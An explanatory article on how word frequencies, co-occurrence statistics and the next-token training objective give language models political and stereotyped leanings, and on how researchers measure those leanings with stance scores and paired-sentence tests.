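# How Word Frequencies in Training Data Give Language Models Political, Moral and Interpersonal Leanings

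## What corpora, word counts and leanings are

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, whose patterns shape what it later produces about politics, morals and people. The results differ between models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models, which are models that score the answers of other models. One developer built both using the same human preference data, one on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom".

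A leaning is a consistent tendency of this kind towards one side, value or type of person. Calling it a leaning doesn't imply that it is wrong. One possible explanation for leanings is frequency, meaning how often words, claims and names appear in the training text, and how often they appear together.

### From corpus to assistant

A model's corpus is the text a developer trains it on. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) list the sizes of several open corpora in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*. A version of the Pile without duplicates takes up 451 gigabytes. Dolma 3, which the Allen Institute for AI used to train its OLMo 3 models, takes up 4.05 terabytes and is mostly web pages.

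Before training, software splits the corpus into tokens, each a word or part of a word. "Freedom" is a single token for both Gemma and Llama, as are fragments such as "Lib" and "Wis", which can begin "Liberty" and "Wisdom".

Pre-training is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this across the corpus. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, formally defines a language as a probability distribution over sequences of words, and a language model as a second distribution that should come as close to the first as possible. The model is therefore judged by how closely it matches the text,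 even when the text is false or cruel.

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but is not yet good at following instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. OLMo 3's post-training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model kept predicting the next token, but now on 3 gigabytes of tasks and answers in dialogue form. The next stage was preference optimisation, in which the model learned from 810 megabytes of comparisons between better and worse answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning, mainly on mathematics and code. Some developers also add a stage between pre-training and post-training, often called mid-training, in which next-token prediction continues on a smaller and cleaner corpus. About a tenth of OLMo 3's pre-training computation went to this stage.

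The fine-tuning data for OLMo 3 is thus less than a thousandth the size of the corpus. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) conjecture that the prediction phase shapes a model's basic nature more than later tuning does, because it is longer. Size alone cannot settle which has more influence, since a few gigabytes of example answers, unlike most of a web corpus, bear directly on how an assistant talks.

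### Three kinds of frequency

The simplest kind of frequency is how often a word appears, and even this can affect a model's behaviour. The number 30 is much more common in text than 29. In one example from McCoy and colleagues, GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, was asked to count letters and answered 30 for both a string of 30 letters and a string of 29.

Co-occurrence is the appearance of two words in the same stretch of text. "Nurse" appears far more often near "hospital" than near "theater", and more often in sentences with "she" or "her" than in sentences with "he" or "his". You can't find either pattern by counting "nurse" alone.

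To estimate how often writers argue a position, Ceron and colleagues used language models to sort documents from training corpora by political side, and then by whether each supported or opposed a policy such as a larger welfare state. Counting words would not have been enough, because an article arguing that immigrants commit more crime than other people and an article arguing that they do not both put "immigrants" beside "crime". *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) describes a similar problem with a program that collects general claims from text. The program produced 327 extractions of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun, and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. If the program misses a "not", it can extract the second claim from a sentence that denies it.

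### Pointwise mutual information

Common words meet often by chance, so a raw count of joint appearances is a poor measure of association. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares the joint count with the count that chance would give. For two words *u* and *v*,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(u,v)=\log_2\frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

where *P(u)* is the share of text windows that contain *u*, and *P(u,v)* the share that contain both words. A PMI of zero means that the words meet exactly as often as independent words would. Each additional point means a doubling, and a negative value means that they meet less often than chance predicts.

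In an invented corpus of 1,000,000 windows, "immigrants" appears in 1,000 windows, while "crime" and "work" each appear in 10,000, or one in a hundred. If the words were independent, "crime" and "work" would each appear in 10 of the "immigrants" windows. In this corpus, "crime" appears in 40 of them, four times the chance level, so its PMI with "immigrants" is log₂(4) = 2. "Work" appears in 20, twice the chance level, so its PMI is log₂(2) = 1. The association gap is the difference between the two values, 2 − 1 = 1. A gap of 1 means that "immigrants" is twice as strongly associated with "crime" as with "work", measured against chance.

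The count of "immigrants" cancels out in this subtraction because it affects both values equally. The measure also hides how common the other words are. If "crime" appeared in 100,000 windows and shared 400 with "immigrants", its PMI would still be 2, though the pair would appear ten times as often in the training data. PMI is also unreliable for rare words, because a single shared window is weak evidence but can produce a high value. A word found in only 10 windows needs to share just one of them with "immigrants" to reach a PMI of about 6.6.

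In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) account for word frequency separately when they compare association gaps with models' preferences. They count two words as co-occurring when they appear within 40 words of each other, and they add one to every count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero for pairs that never co-occur. Their version of pointwise mutual information (PMI) divides by the number of words in the corpus instead of the number of windows. Because each word has some 80 neighbouring positions, two unrelated words would score about log₂(80), or 6.3, instead of zero. This constant cancels when one PMI is subtracted from another, so the gap is still meaningful even though the individual values are not.

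### Leanings on values and on people

A value-laden bias is a leaning on a political or moral question. For example, Ceron and colleagues gave models the statement "Childcare being free for all parents for at least three days a ...". A model that agrees however the researchers phrase the statement has a leaning on social welfare, but they can't detect one if it agrees half the time and disagrees the other half. Researchers can condense such answers into a single number called a stance score.

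An interpersonal bias is a leaning in how a model judges or describes people, groups and relationships. Yahia and colleagues use pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". A model that assigns a higher probability to "lazy" leans towards the stereotype on that pair. This test doesn't require asking the model for its opinion of Italians, and the model may never state the leaning explicitly.

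The two kinds overlap. A corpus that associates "immigrants" with "crime" could affect both a model's answers about border policy and its description of an immigrant neighbour. They still require different evidence, because an opinion about policy is usually a whole argument, while a stereotype can be little more than a group and an adjective.

### What "bias" means

The word "bias" has no moral content in its oldest technical use. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, trace it to the game of bowls, where it referred to the uneven weighting that makes a ball curve. A statistical skew in a corpus is a bias in this sense. The association gap of 1 in the invented example is a skew, regardless of its cause or what anyone thinks of it.

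"Bias" can also mean a departure from a standard. Danks and London (2017) define it this way in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* and allow for different standards, such as statistical and moral ones. In classical statistics, the bias of an estimate is its distance from the true value. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) distinguishes this statistical bias from social bias, a skew that works against particular groups. A model can have social bias without statistical bias. If it reproduced its corpus perfectly, it would have no error relative to the corpus but would repeat every prejudice in it.

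Whether a model counts as biased depends on which standard applies, and writers often don't name one. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) criticize this omission in *From Bias to Positionality*, citing Ghosh and Wilson's finding that 82% of 189 papers on AI bias gave no working definition of the term. The law may provide a standard for a hiring system, but there is no obvious one for a general conversation about childcare or immigration. Ceron and colleagues reject equal room for every opinion as a target, since it would extend to defenses of Nazism. They use the word "stances" for models because readers tend to take "bias" to mean something that needs correcting.

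Finally, people call a model biased when it does harm. The harm may be allocative, as when a system denies someone a loan or a job, or representational, as when it demeans a group. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a survey of research on bias in language technology, urges researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, how, and to whom.

Resnik argues that training on next-word probabilities gives a model no basis for distinguishing between regularities that people treat differently. In the United States, a nurse is a healthcare worker, is likely to wear blue at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first fact is part of the word's meaning. The second is only a custom, but nobody objects to using it as a clue. Using the third to guess at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit would give offence, even if the odds supported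 the guess. All three enter the corpus as the same kind of pattern. The model may still be able to describe the difference when a user asks.

He also tries to express the point mathematically. His value-free definition of bias is

$$B=\frac{1}{D\big(P(o\mid a)\,\|\,P(o)\big)}$$

where *P(o | a)* is the distribution of a system's outputs given an input *a*, *P(o)* is the distribution when the input is ignored, and *D* measures how far apart the two are. A system that pays no attention to the case in front of it has infinite bias. For harmful bias he compares the outputs with those the system would give if its input contained no information that it ought not to use, such as a person's sex. He inverts the distance here too, which seems to be a slip: a system that made no use of the forbidden information would come out as infinitely harmful. The distance itself, without the inversion, fits his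 description better. Either way, somebody has to decide which information is forbidden, and that decision comes from outside the text.

### Frequent text and common opinion

People write about what is notable, which is one reason not to treat a corpus as a very large opinion poll. Gordon and Van Durme called the resulting mismatch between text and the world "reporting bias", and measured it in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, compared with 610,000 for "hugged" and 725,000 for "breathed". Writers said someone "was late" about fifteen times as often as they said someone "was on time". They mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

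Their explanation is that speakers try to be informative and interesting. People rarely mention that a man has two legs or that a pencil is yellow, because the listener already assumes it. The same habit should affect writing about people and politics. For example, a family that gets on well with its foreign neighbours has little reason to write about it.

A model need not copy such distortions exactly. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked language models for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large ones overcome some of the reporting bias in local co-occurrences. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), however, reports that models trained on images and captions reason poorly about the kinds of information that people leave out of captions. Both studies deal with facts that a researcher can check against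 the world, so neither shows that a model can recover opinions that people hold but seldom write down.

Another reason is that some people write far more than others. *Disproportionate Voices* (Kim and Noh, 2025) analysed 260 million comments by 6.2 million users of Naver News, South Korea's largest news platform. The most active 10% of commenters wrote 50.11% of the comments, while the least active 50% wrote 14.99%. Participation was most unequal under political news, and frequent commenters were more likely to be hostile. *Relationship between ideology and language in the Catalan independence context* (2026) found that more active Twitter users were more likely to hold extreme positions. A corpus built from such platforms would contain far more text per person from the most active users, whose tone and views differ from those of other users.

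Corpora also leave out opinions that people keep to themselves, which further distorts the record. Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities, has been a source for some training corpora. In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) compared what its political communities post with what their members think. In the community r/politics, 74.4% of shared content was liberal, while 58.6% of active members described themselves as liberal. The comparison is rough because posts there must link to approved news outlets, and the researchers classified the outlets, not the posters' own words. Their survey, which collected 439 responses across twelve communities, gives more direct evidence. Participants who believed they were in the minority on a topic stayed silent 72.1% of the time and were half as likely to post as those who thought the majority agreed with them. The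 sample is small and covers only Reddit, but members considered the topics acceptable to discuss, so a ban on the subject does not explain the silence.

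## Why predicting the next word turns frequencies into preferences

The scoring rule used in pre-training pulls the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the corpus, whatever produced those frequencies. Pre-training therefore doesn't correct for some people writing often and others not at all.

### The loss and its minimum

The score is the cross-entropy loss. If a model gives probability *q* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *q*. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.693 and 0.01 costs 4.6. The unit is the nat, which goes with the natural logarithm. The loss on a corpus of *N* tokens is the average

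$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln q(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make *L* smaller.

To find the minimum, take every place in the corpus where the same context *c* occurs. If the token *x* comes next in a share *p(x | c)* of those places, the average loss there is

$$-\sum_x p(x\mid c)\,\ln q(x\mid c)=H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first term, the entropy, depends only on the corpus, so training can't change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the corpus's. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the probability the model gives each token equals the frequency with which that token follows the context in the corpus.

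Suppose the opening of a sentence occurs 100 times, and 70 writers continue it with A and 30 with B. A model that gives A probability *q* and B probability 1 − *q* has an average loss of −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*), regardless of whether A is true or fair. The loss is 0.693 nats at *q* = 0.5, falls to its minimum of 0.611 at *q* = 0.7, and rises to 0.765 at *q* = 0.9. Training thus penalises a model both for treating the two continuations as equally likely and for exaggerating the majority.

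However, the mathematics sets the target only for contexts in the corpus, so it doesn't determine how a model will answer a new question. Apart from short phrases, few contexts occur 100 times, and most long passages occur once. A model handles a new passage with the same internal numbers that it adjusted on millions of others, so its answer depends on which of those passages it treats as similar.

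### How a 70% majority becomes 100% of answers

A model outputs a list of probabilities, and a separate procedure, called decoding, picks a token from it. Sampling picks a token at random according to those probabilities, so in the example A would appear in 70% of answers. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so A would appear in every answer.

Many systems use a setting between the two, called temperature (*T*). The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At *T* = 0.5, the 70% becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. At *T* = 0.25, it becomes 97%. A mild tendency in the corpus can therefore look like a firm conviction in the answers, although neither the corpus nor the model has changed.

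Greedy decoding doesn't always favour the majority opinion, because it picks the most likely next token, and people who share an opinion can word it differently. For example, 70 of 100 writers might support a policy, with 25 of them beginning their answer with "Yes", 25 with "Absolutely" and 20 with "Certainly", while the 30 opponents all begin with "No". The most likely first word is then "No", so greedy decoding would give the minority's answer every time.

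The first word also affects the rest of the answer. Once a model has produced "Yes", that word is part of the context, and the probabilities for the next words reflect how texts that begin with "Yes" continue. Even with sampling, a long answer therefore tends to stay on one side instead of being 70% for the policy and 30% against it.

### What a model learns first

A model that could not use context would predict best by giving each word a probability equal to its overall frequency. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues, 2022) notes this and shows that translation models do much the same early in training, when their output closely matches single-word frequencies whatever the input. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports a similar progression in language models, whose predictions first approached the frequencies of single words,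 then those of word pairs, and then moved away from both.

The most extensive test, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025), covers 1,418 snapshots of models at different points in training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and came from three types of network and two corpora. For words in sentences absent from the training data, the researchers compared each model's log-probability with how often the word occurs, how often it follows the preceding four words, and how similar its meaning is to the rest of the sentence. At the point where single-word frequency mattered most, these three measures together explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in the log-probabilities.

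Later in training, the models relied less on single words and more on longer sequences, and this shift was greater in the larger models. But they continued to give common words more probability than the longer sequences justified. Even in the largest models, the three measures explained at least half of the variation at the end of training. The rest could reflect something more like an argument, and the largest models had only 12 billion parameters, which is small for a current model.

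The order may follow from the mathematics of training. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) derive formulas for the internal numbers of a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in the first steps of training. The part that converts the model's internal state into predictions grows in proportion to *sη*, where *s* is the number of steps and *η* the size of each step. It starts out as a table of word pairs, with the entry

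$$\bar B_{ij}=P(i)\,P(j\mid i)-\frac{P(i)}{|V|}$$

for word *j* directly after word *i*, where |*V*| is the number of words in the vocabulary. The part that passes on information from earlier words grows roughly as (*sη*)²/2. The part that decides which earlier words to attend to grows roughly as (*sη*)⁴/8. When *sη* is 0.02, these factors are 0.02, 0.0002 and 0.00000002, which suggests why simple pairs appear before longer context.

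On a corpus of children's stories, the formulas produced recognisable associations, such as "red" with "truck" and "fish" with "pond". Im and colleagues also compared the formulas with Pythia-1.4B, an open model with saved copies from throughout its training. The match was very strong early in training and weakened as the model learned more than association. Each entry in the table of pairs is multiplied by *P(i)*, the frequency of the first word. If the same holds for names of groups, a model should form associations with frequently mentioned groups sooner than with rarely mentioned ones.

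Dates of this kind require care because a model can encode information before its output shows it. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave the words "The keys to the cabinet" to a copy of Pythia-1B from early in training, and it preferred the incorrect "is". When they applied the finished model's output stage to the same internal state, the preference changed to "are". The experiment concerned grammar, but the same delay could make a model seem to learn a stereotype later than it did.

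### Where a transformer stores word frequency

A transformer turns the text so far into a vector, a list of numbers called the hidden state. The last stage, or prediction head, multiplies this vector by a large output matrix with one row for each token, which gives every token a score. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. Many models also have bias terms in the head, which are fixed numbers that the model adds whatever the text. ("Bias" here is only an engineering term for an offset.)

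A fixed offset is a natural way to encode word frequency, since neither depends on context. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, tested this by deleting bias terms from two older families of models, GPT-2 and BERT. They measured the KL divergence between a model's average prediction and the word frequencies of its corpus. In the smallest GPT-2, deleting one bias vector raised the divergence from 0.14 to 0.83. Probability shifted from common words to rare ones.

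The effect was much weaker in larger models. In the two largest versions of GPT-2, the divergence rose only from 0.14 to 0.17, so most of the frequency information must be elsewhere in the network. Weakening the vector in the largest model made its text slightly more varied and hardly affected its ability to predict human writing. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 further on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the correlation between the vector and word frequencies in the new texts rose from 0.38 to 0.62. The correlation with word frequencies in the original corpus fell only from 0.78 to 0.73, so the further training had added new frequencies without erasing the old ones.

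Meister and colleagues put the frequencies in by hand. Before training their translation models, they set the bias of the final layer to the logarithm of each token's frequency. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so the model's probabilities become a product:

$$q(v\mid c)\;\propto\;\underbrace{e^{\,\text{score}(v,\,c)}}_{\text{context}}\times\underbrace{P(v)}_{\text{frequency}}$$

The context score then only has to learn how the current text changes the odds. On five of six datasets, the translations were as good as or better than those of ordinary models. Without this initialization, the final bias barely moved from its starting value during training. This is consistent with the GPT-2 result, because the influential bias vector there belongs to an earlier step in the head.

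The same split exists in the corpus counts themselves. The definition of PMI can be rearranged as

$$\log_2 P(v\mid u)=\log_2 P(v)+\mathrm{PMI}(u,v)$$

In the invented corpus of the previous section, "crime" appears in 1% of all windows and in 4% of those with "immigrants", a fourfold increase that corresponds to a PMI of 2. A model that matches such counts will therefore give a high probability both to words that are strongly associated with the context and to words that are merely common.

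This complicates tests of stereotypes. A model could score "lazy" above "diligent" in a sentence about Italians because writers associate the word with Italians, or because they use it more often about everyone. Common words have the most influence when a model is unsure. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identified units in the last layer of several models that raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. This moves the output towards or away from plain word frequencies, which the models fall back on when they are highly uncertain.

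Newer models also represent frequent words somewhat separately from other words. In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. They traced the scores of the 100 most frequent tokens mainly to the directions that the output matrix stretches most and least. Removing those directions affected rare or randomly chosen tokens much less. The companies don't publish their training corpora, so the researchers estimated word frequencies from an open corpus.

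### Word vectors as compressed co-occurrence

The clearest mathematical link between co-occurrence and what a model learns comes from word2vec, a program that predates the transformer and gives each word a vector. It trains on pairs of words that appear near each other in the corpus, and for every real pair it also draws *k* fake pairs at random. It estimates the probability that a pair is real as 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where *x* is the dot product of the two words' vectors, and adjusts the vectors to better distinguish real pairs from fake ones.

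Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this training leads. In the same invented corpus, "immigrants" and "crime" occur together 40 times, against 10 by chance. With *k* = 5 the program sees 40 real pairs and about 50 fake ones. Its best estimate of the probability that the pair is real is 40/90, which requires e^x = 40/50. In general,

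$$x=\ln\frac{\text{real pairs}}{k\times\text{pairs expected by chance}}=\mathrm{PMI}-\ln k$$

with PMI in natural logarithms. For "immigrants" and "work", with 20 real pairs, e^x is 20/50. The difference between the two values of *x* is ln 2, which is the association gap of 1 from the previous section in different units. Word2vec never computes PMI, but its training objective leads to it.

The equation is exact only if the vectors are long enough to store every pair separately. In practice, each vector has a few hundred numbers and the vocabulary has perhaps 200,000 words, so the fit is approximate, and it is more accurate for frequent pairs than for rare ones. Compression also gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, so deleting the sentences that pair two words may not remove the association between them.

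In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied why the vectors for the names of the months form a circle in calendar order. They proved that in models like word2vec, the circle arises because how often two months appear together depends on the time between them. They found similar shapes in large language models. They then removed every co-occurrence of one month with another from the statistics of English Wikipedia. The vectors still formed a circle in the right order, because "ski" still appeared more with "December" and "beach" more with "August".

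If associations with groups of people work the same way, deleting every sentence that contains both "immigrants" and "crime" could leave much of the association in place, because words such as "border", "police" and "illegal" would still connect them. Counting only how often the two words appear together would then understate what a model learns from the corpus. Nobody has shown this for immigrants with the same method, and social associations may be less regular than the calendar.

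*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the theory to categories and subcategories, using the finding that words co-occur less the further apart they are in a tree of concepts. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports a strong correlation in working transformers between word co-occurrence and the average pattern of attention between words.

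Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked how often two names must appear together in training text for a large model to learn a simple mapping between them. They took factual relations, such as a country and its capital, and tested whether a single operation, multiplying by a matrix and adding a vector, could turn the model's internal state for "France" into its state for "Paris", and do the same for other countries. They then counted how often the names in each pair appeared together in the training text, which for OLMo meant searching about 2 trillion tokens.

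The operation worked better for relations whose pairs co-occurred more often (a correlation of 0.82). The frequency of either name alone correlated less strongly with its success. The operation became almost fully reliable at an average of about 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B. This was true whether the model reached that number early or late in training.

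The result is a correlation, and models can also learn facts that appear infrequently. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, and the simple operation worked for 44% of them, yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples. The study also left social associations for later work. Merullo and colleagues note that models associate pilots with men, but that "pilot" doesn't lead to "man" the way "France" leads to "Paris".

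### From association to opinion

Learning an association between words doesn't by itself give a model an opinion, because a model can learn that writers often quote a claim without learning to assert it. Suppose a false claim about immigrants appears in 1,000 articles, and 900 of them are fact-checks that introduce it with "There is no evidence that". Counting how often the claim appears misses the denials, but the cross-entropy loss depends on what follows each context. It trains the model to give the claim a high probability after "There is no evidence that". If articles in the corpus answer questions about whether the claim is true with "No", it also trains the model to give "No" a high probability after such questions.

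Authors raise a similar difficulty. A corpus contains conservatives, socialists, novelists and people who argue for fun, and text from one of them is a poor guide to the next. A model lowers its loss if it works out from the context what kind of person is writing. Its prediction is then a weighted sum over kinds of author *a*:

$$q(x\mid c)=\sum_a P(a\mid c)\,P(x\mid a,c)$$

If 70% of the authors in a corpus always favour A and 30% always favour B, A has a probability of 0.7 when the text gives no clue about its author. If the text so far is nine times as likely to be written by any given supporter of B as by any given supporter of A, the probability that the author supports B rises from 30% to (9 × 0.3) / (9 × 0.3 + 0.7), or 79%. B is then the more likely continuation, even though most authors in the corpus favour A. On this view, a model can continue text in many voices and the prompt influences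 which one it uses, so the model doesn't hold the average opinion of its corpus.

The objection is strong because it uses the same mathematics as the frequency account. Frequency still matters, since the number of authors of each kind sets the starting odds. But an assistant answers in the style of a polite, helpful expert, so the opinions common in text of that style might predict its answers better than the opinions common across the whole corpus.

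Models sometimes fall short of this ideal and use frequency as a substitute for judgement. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, asked models whether one statement follows from another. For example, "X whispers to Y" implies "X talks to Y", but not the other way round. General verbs such as "talk" are usually more common than specific ones such as "whisper", so a model can often get the answer right by checking whether the conclusion has the more common verb.

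The researchers separated the questions where this shortcut works from those where it misleads. Llama-3-8B scored 74.0 on the first group and 61.7 on the second, on a scale where guessing gives 50 and perfect discrimination gives 100. Further training on examples of such inferences raised the scores to 85.2 and 62.5, so almost all of the improvement came where frequency pointed to the right answer. The questions where the shortcut fails may also be harder for other reasons, so reliance on frequency may not explain the whole gap. But it is harder for those reasons to explain why the gap grew after training, because the questions were the same.

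These questions have little to do with politics, but they bear on the claim in the fact-checks. The 900 articles protect a model against the claim only if it gives enough weight to "There is no evidence that". Michaelov and colleagues cite earlier findings that larger models still predict common phrases, and words related to the context, when they should not. Repeating a claim could therefore make a model somewhat more likely to produce it, even when the people repeating it are denying it.

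### Is frequency the cause of an assistant's opinions?

One reason to think word frequencies shape a model's preferences is that the loss rewards the model only for matching its corpus. The studies of word vectors and factual relations also find traces of corpus counts inside the models. Most developers never chose preferences such as the Gemma-based reward model's for "Love" over "Freedom", so the training text is the obvious place to look for their source.

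If this account is right, a base model should already have the leanings of the assistant trained from it. Models trained on the same corpus should have similar leanings even when different companies post-train them. A model should be most one-sided on the topics where its corpus is most one-sided. Above all, adding text that favours one side should move the model towards that side, and adding more should move it further.

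The counterargument is that training teaches a model to predict text from its whole context, and an assistant expresses its opinions in one particular context, which post-training largely creates. Post-training may only need to select one of the voices the model has already learned. The assistant could then disagree with most of its training data, just as the model in the example favoured B after the right opening.

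If a model's answers depend on who seems to be speaking, two assistants built from the same base model could have quite different politics, and a sentence in the prompt about the speaker should change the answers a great deal. Adding training text that favors one side should have little effect if its authors sound nothing like an assistant, and a larger effect if it reads like a helpful expert's answers. A strict frequency account that counts only words or claims would not predict that difference.

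The two accounts can both be partly right: the corpus supplies the voices and their initial probabilities, and post-training changes those probabilities. On present theory this seems the most plausible reading, but it is also the hardest to refute, since it allows almost any result unless someone specifies how large each effect should be. Experiments that change one stage and hold the other fixed can measure these effects, but they need to record probabilities as well as answers. If researchers cut the share of text favouring A from 70% to 55%, greedy decoding could still produce A every time, and frequency would seem to have no effect.

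## How a model's leanings are measured

Researchers measure leanings either from the text a model produces or from the numbers inside it, such as its probabilities and word vectors. With either approach, they can mistake the effects of word frequency, sentence length or question wording for an opinion.

### Agree-or-disagree statements

The most direct method is to show a model a political statement and ask whether it agrees. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk et al., 2024) uses 239 statements from voting advice applications, which are questionnaires that help voters find the party closest to their views. Parties in seven European countries had answered these statements for elections between 2021 and 2023. Annotators marked which statements favour or oppose each of eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter migration rules.

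A model may react to the wording of a statement, so the researchers used six versions of each: the original, three paraphrases, a negation with a word such as "not", and an opposite that reverses the meaning without a negation. They combined each version with six instructions, each in two forms that listed the answer options in opposite orders. This gave 6 × 12 = 72 prompts per statement. The model answered each prompt 30 times, giving 2,160 answers per statement.

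In their later study of training corpora, Ceron and colleagues condense the answers into a stance score for each policy *p* and model *m*:

$$\mathrm{Stance}(p,m)=\frac{1}{|J_p|}\sum_{j\in J_p}a_{p,j}\,r_{m,j}$$

Here *J_p* is the set of statements about the policy that the model answered. The annotation *a* is 1 if agreeing with the statement means supporting the policy, and −1 if agreeing means opposing the policy. The response *r* runs from −1 (the model always rejects the statement) to 1 (the model always accepts it).

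Suppose three statements concern the welfare state. If 90% of a model's answers favour free childcare and 10% oppose it, *r* = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. For higher pensions, *r* is 0.4. For a cut in unemployment benefit, *r* is −0.6, but *a* is −1, so the statement contributes +0.6. The stance score is (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.6, which indicates fairly consistent support for a larger welfare state.

A score near zero is harder to interpret. The model may be answering at random, or it may firmly support half the proposals and firmly oppose the rest. A habit of agreeing can also look like an opinion. A model that agrees with everything accepts the original statement and its three paraphrases, which counts as support, but also accepts the two reversed versions, which counts as opposition. If all six versions count equally, *r* is (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33, so a model with no view would seem mildly in favour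 of every statement.

A model's tendency to agree with statements also distorts comparisons with political parties. In the 2024 study, left-wing and centre parties tended to agree with the statements and right-wing parties to disagree, so a model that always agreed would have looked left-wing. Ceron and colleagues therefore made separate comparisons with the parties' answers for the statements a model agreed with and those it disagreed with.

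They also kept a statement only if the model stayed on one side when the statement was paraphrased or the options were reordered, switched sides when the statement was reversed, and clearly favoured one side across 30 samples. The remaining answers are more likely to reflect a leaning, but they can make the model seem more opinionated than it is because they leave out the statements on which it was less consistent.

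Many answers failed these tests. The researchers measured consistency with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for systematic disagreement. On a sample of 50 statements, Llama 2 70B scored 0.89 between originals and paraphrases, about the same as six students (0.90). It scored only −0.36 between originals and negations, where a consistent respondent should change sides, while the students scored −0.69. Smaller models did worse, and base models gave no reliable answers. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and reliability rose with size, so current models may answer negated statements more consistently.

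The Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, is less transparent. It turns answers to 62 statements into an economic and a social score, each from −10 to 10, using a formula its makers have not published. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, gave the test to four small open models, using ten wordings of the instruction and two values for each of three decoding settings, including temperature. The decoding settings barely affected the scores. Adding up 62 answers can hide changes in individual ones, so this result is consistent with the earlier calculation that a lower temperature can turn 70% into 97%.

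The wording of the instruction strongly affected Political Compass scores, especially the economic score. On a similar questionnaire called 8 Values, it affected every score of every model. Fine-tuning also moved the scores, whether or not the new text was political. A single Political Compass result therefore depends on the particular prompt as well as the model, and a difference between two models means little unless it holds across many wordings.

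### Paired sentences

Base models are poor at answering questionnaires, but they assign a probability to any sentence. Two common tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, use these probabilities to look for stereotypes. StereoSet keeps the group and changes the description, as in the "lazy" and "diligent" sentences about Italy. CrowS-Pairs usually keeps the description and changes the group, as in "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, and 50% is supposed to mean no leaning.

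Longer sentences usually have lower probabilities, because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. Yahia and colleagues therefore divide each log-probability by the length of the sentence in bytes, which for plain English is the number of characters:

$$\ell(x)=\frac{\ln P(x)}{b(x)},\qquad \text{Score}=\frac{\text{number of pairs with }\ell(\text{stereotype})>\ell(\text{alternative})}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

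Here *b(x)* is the length of the sentence *x* in bytes. *MASCRDM* (2026), a paper about finding compliance risks during training, compares the total log-probabilities without correcting for length.

This choice can reverse the result. "Italy is known for being full of lazy people." is 45 bytes long, and the version with "diligent" is 49. Suppose a model gives them log-probabilities of −36 and −38. The total is higher for "lazy", but the value per byte is higher for "diligent" (−0.776, against −0.800 for "lazy"). The model would therefore count as stereotyped on this pair if scored by totals, but not if scored per byte.

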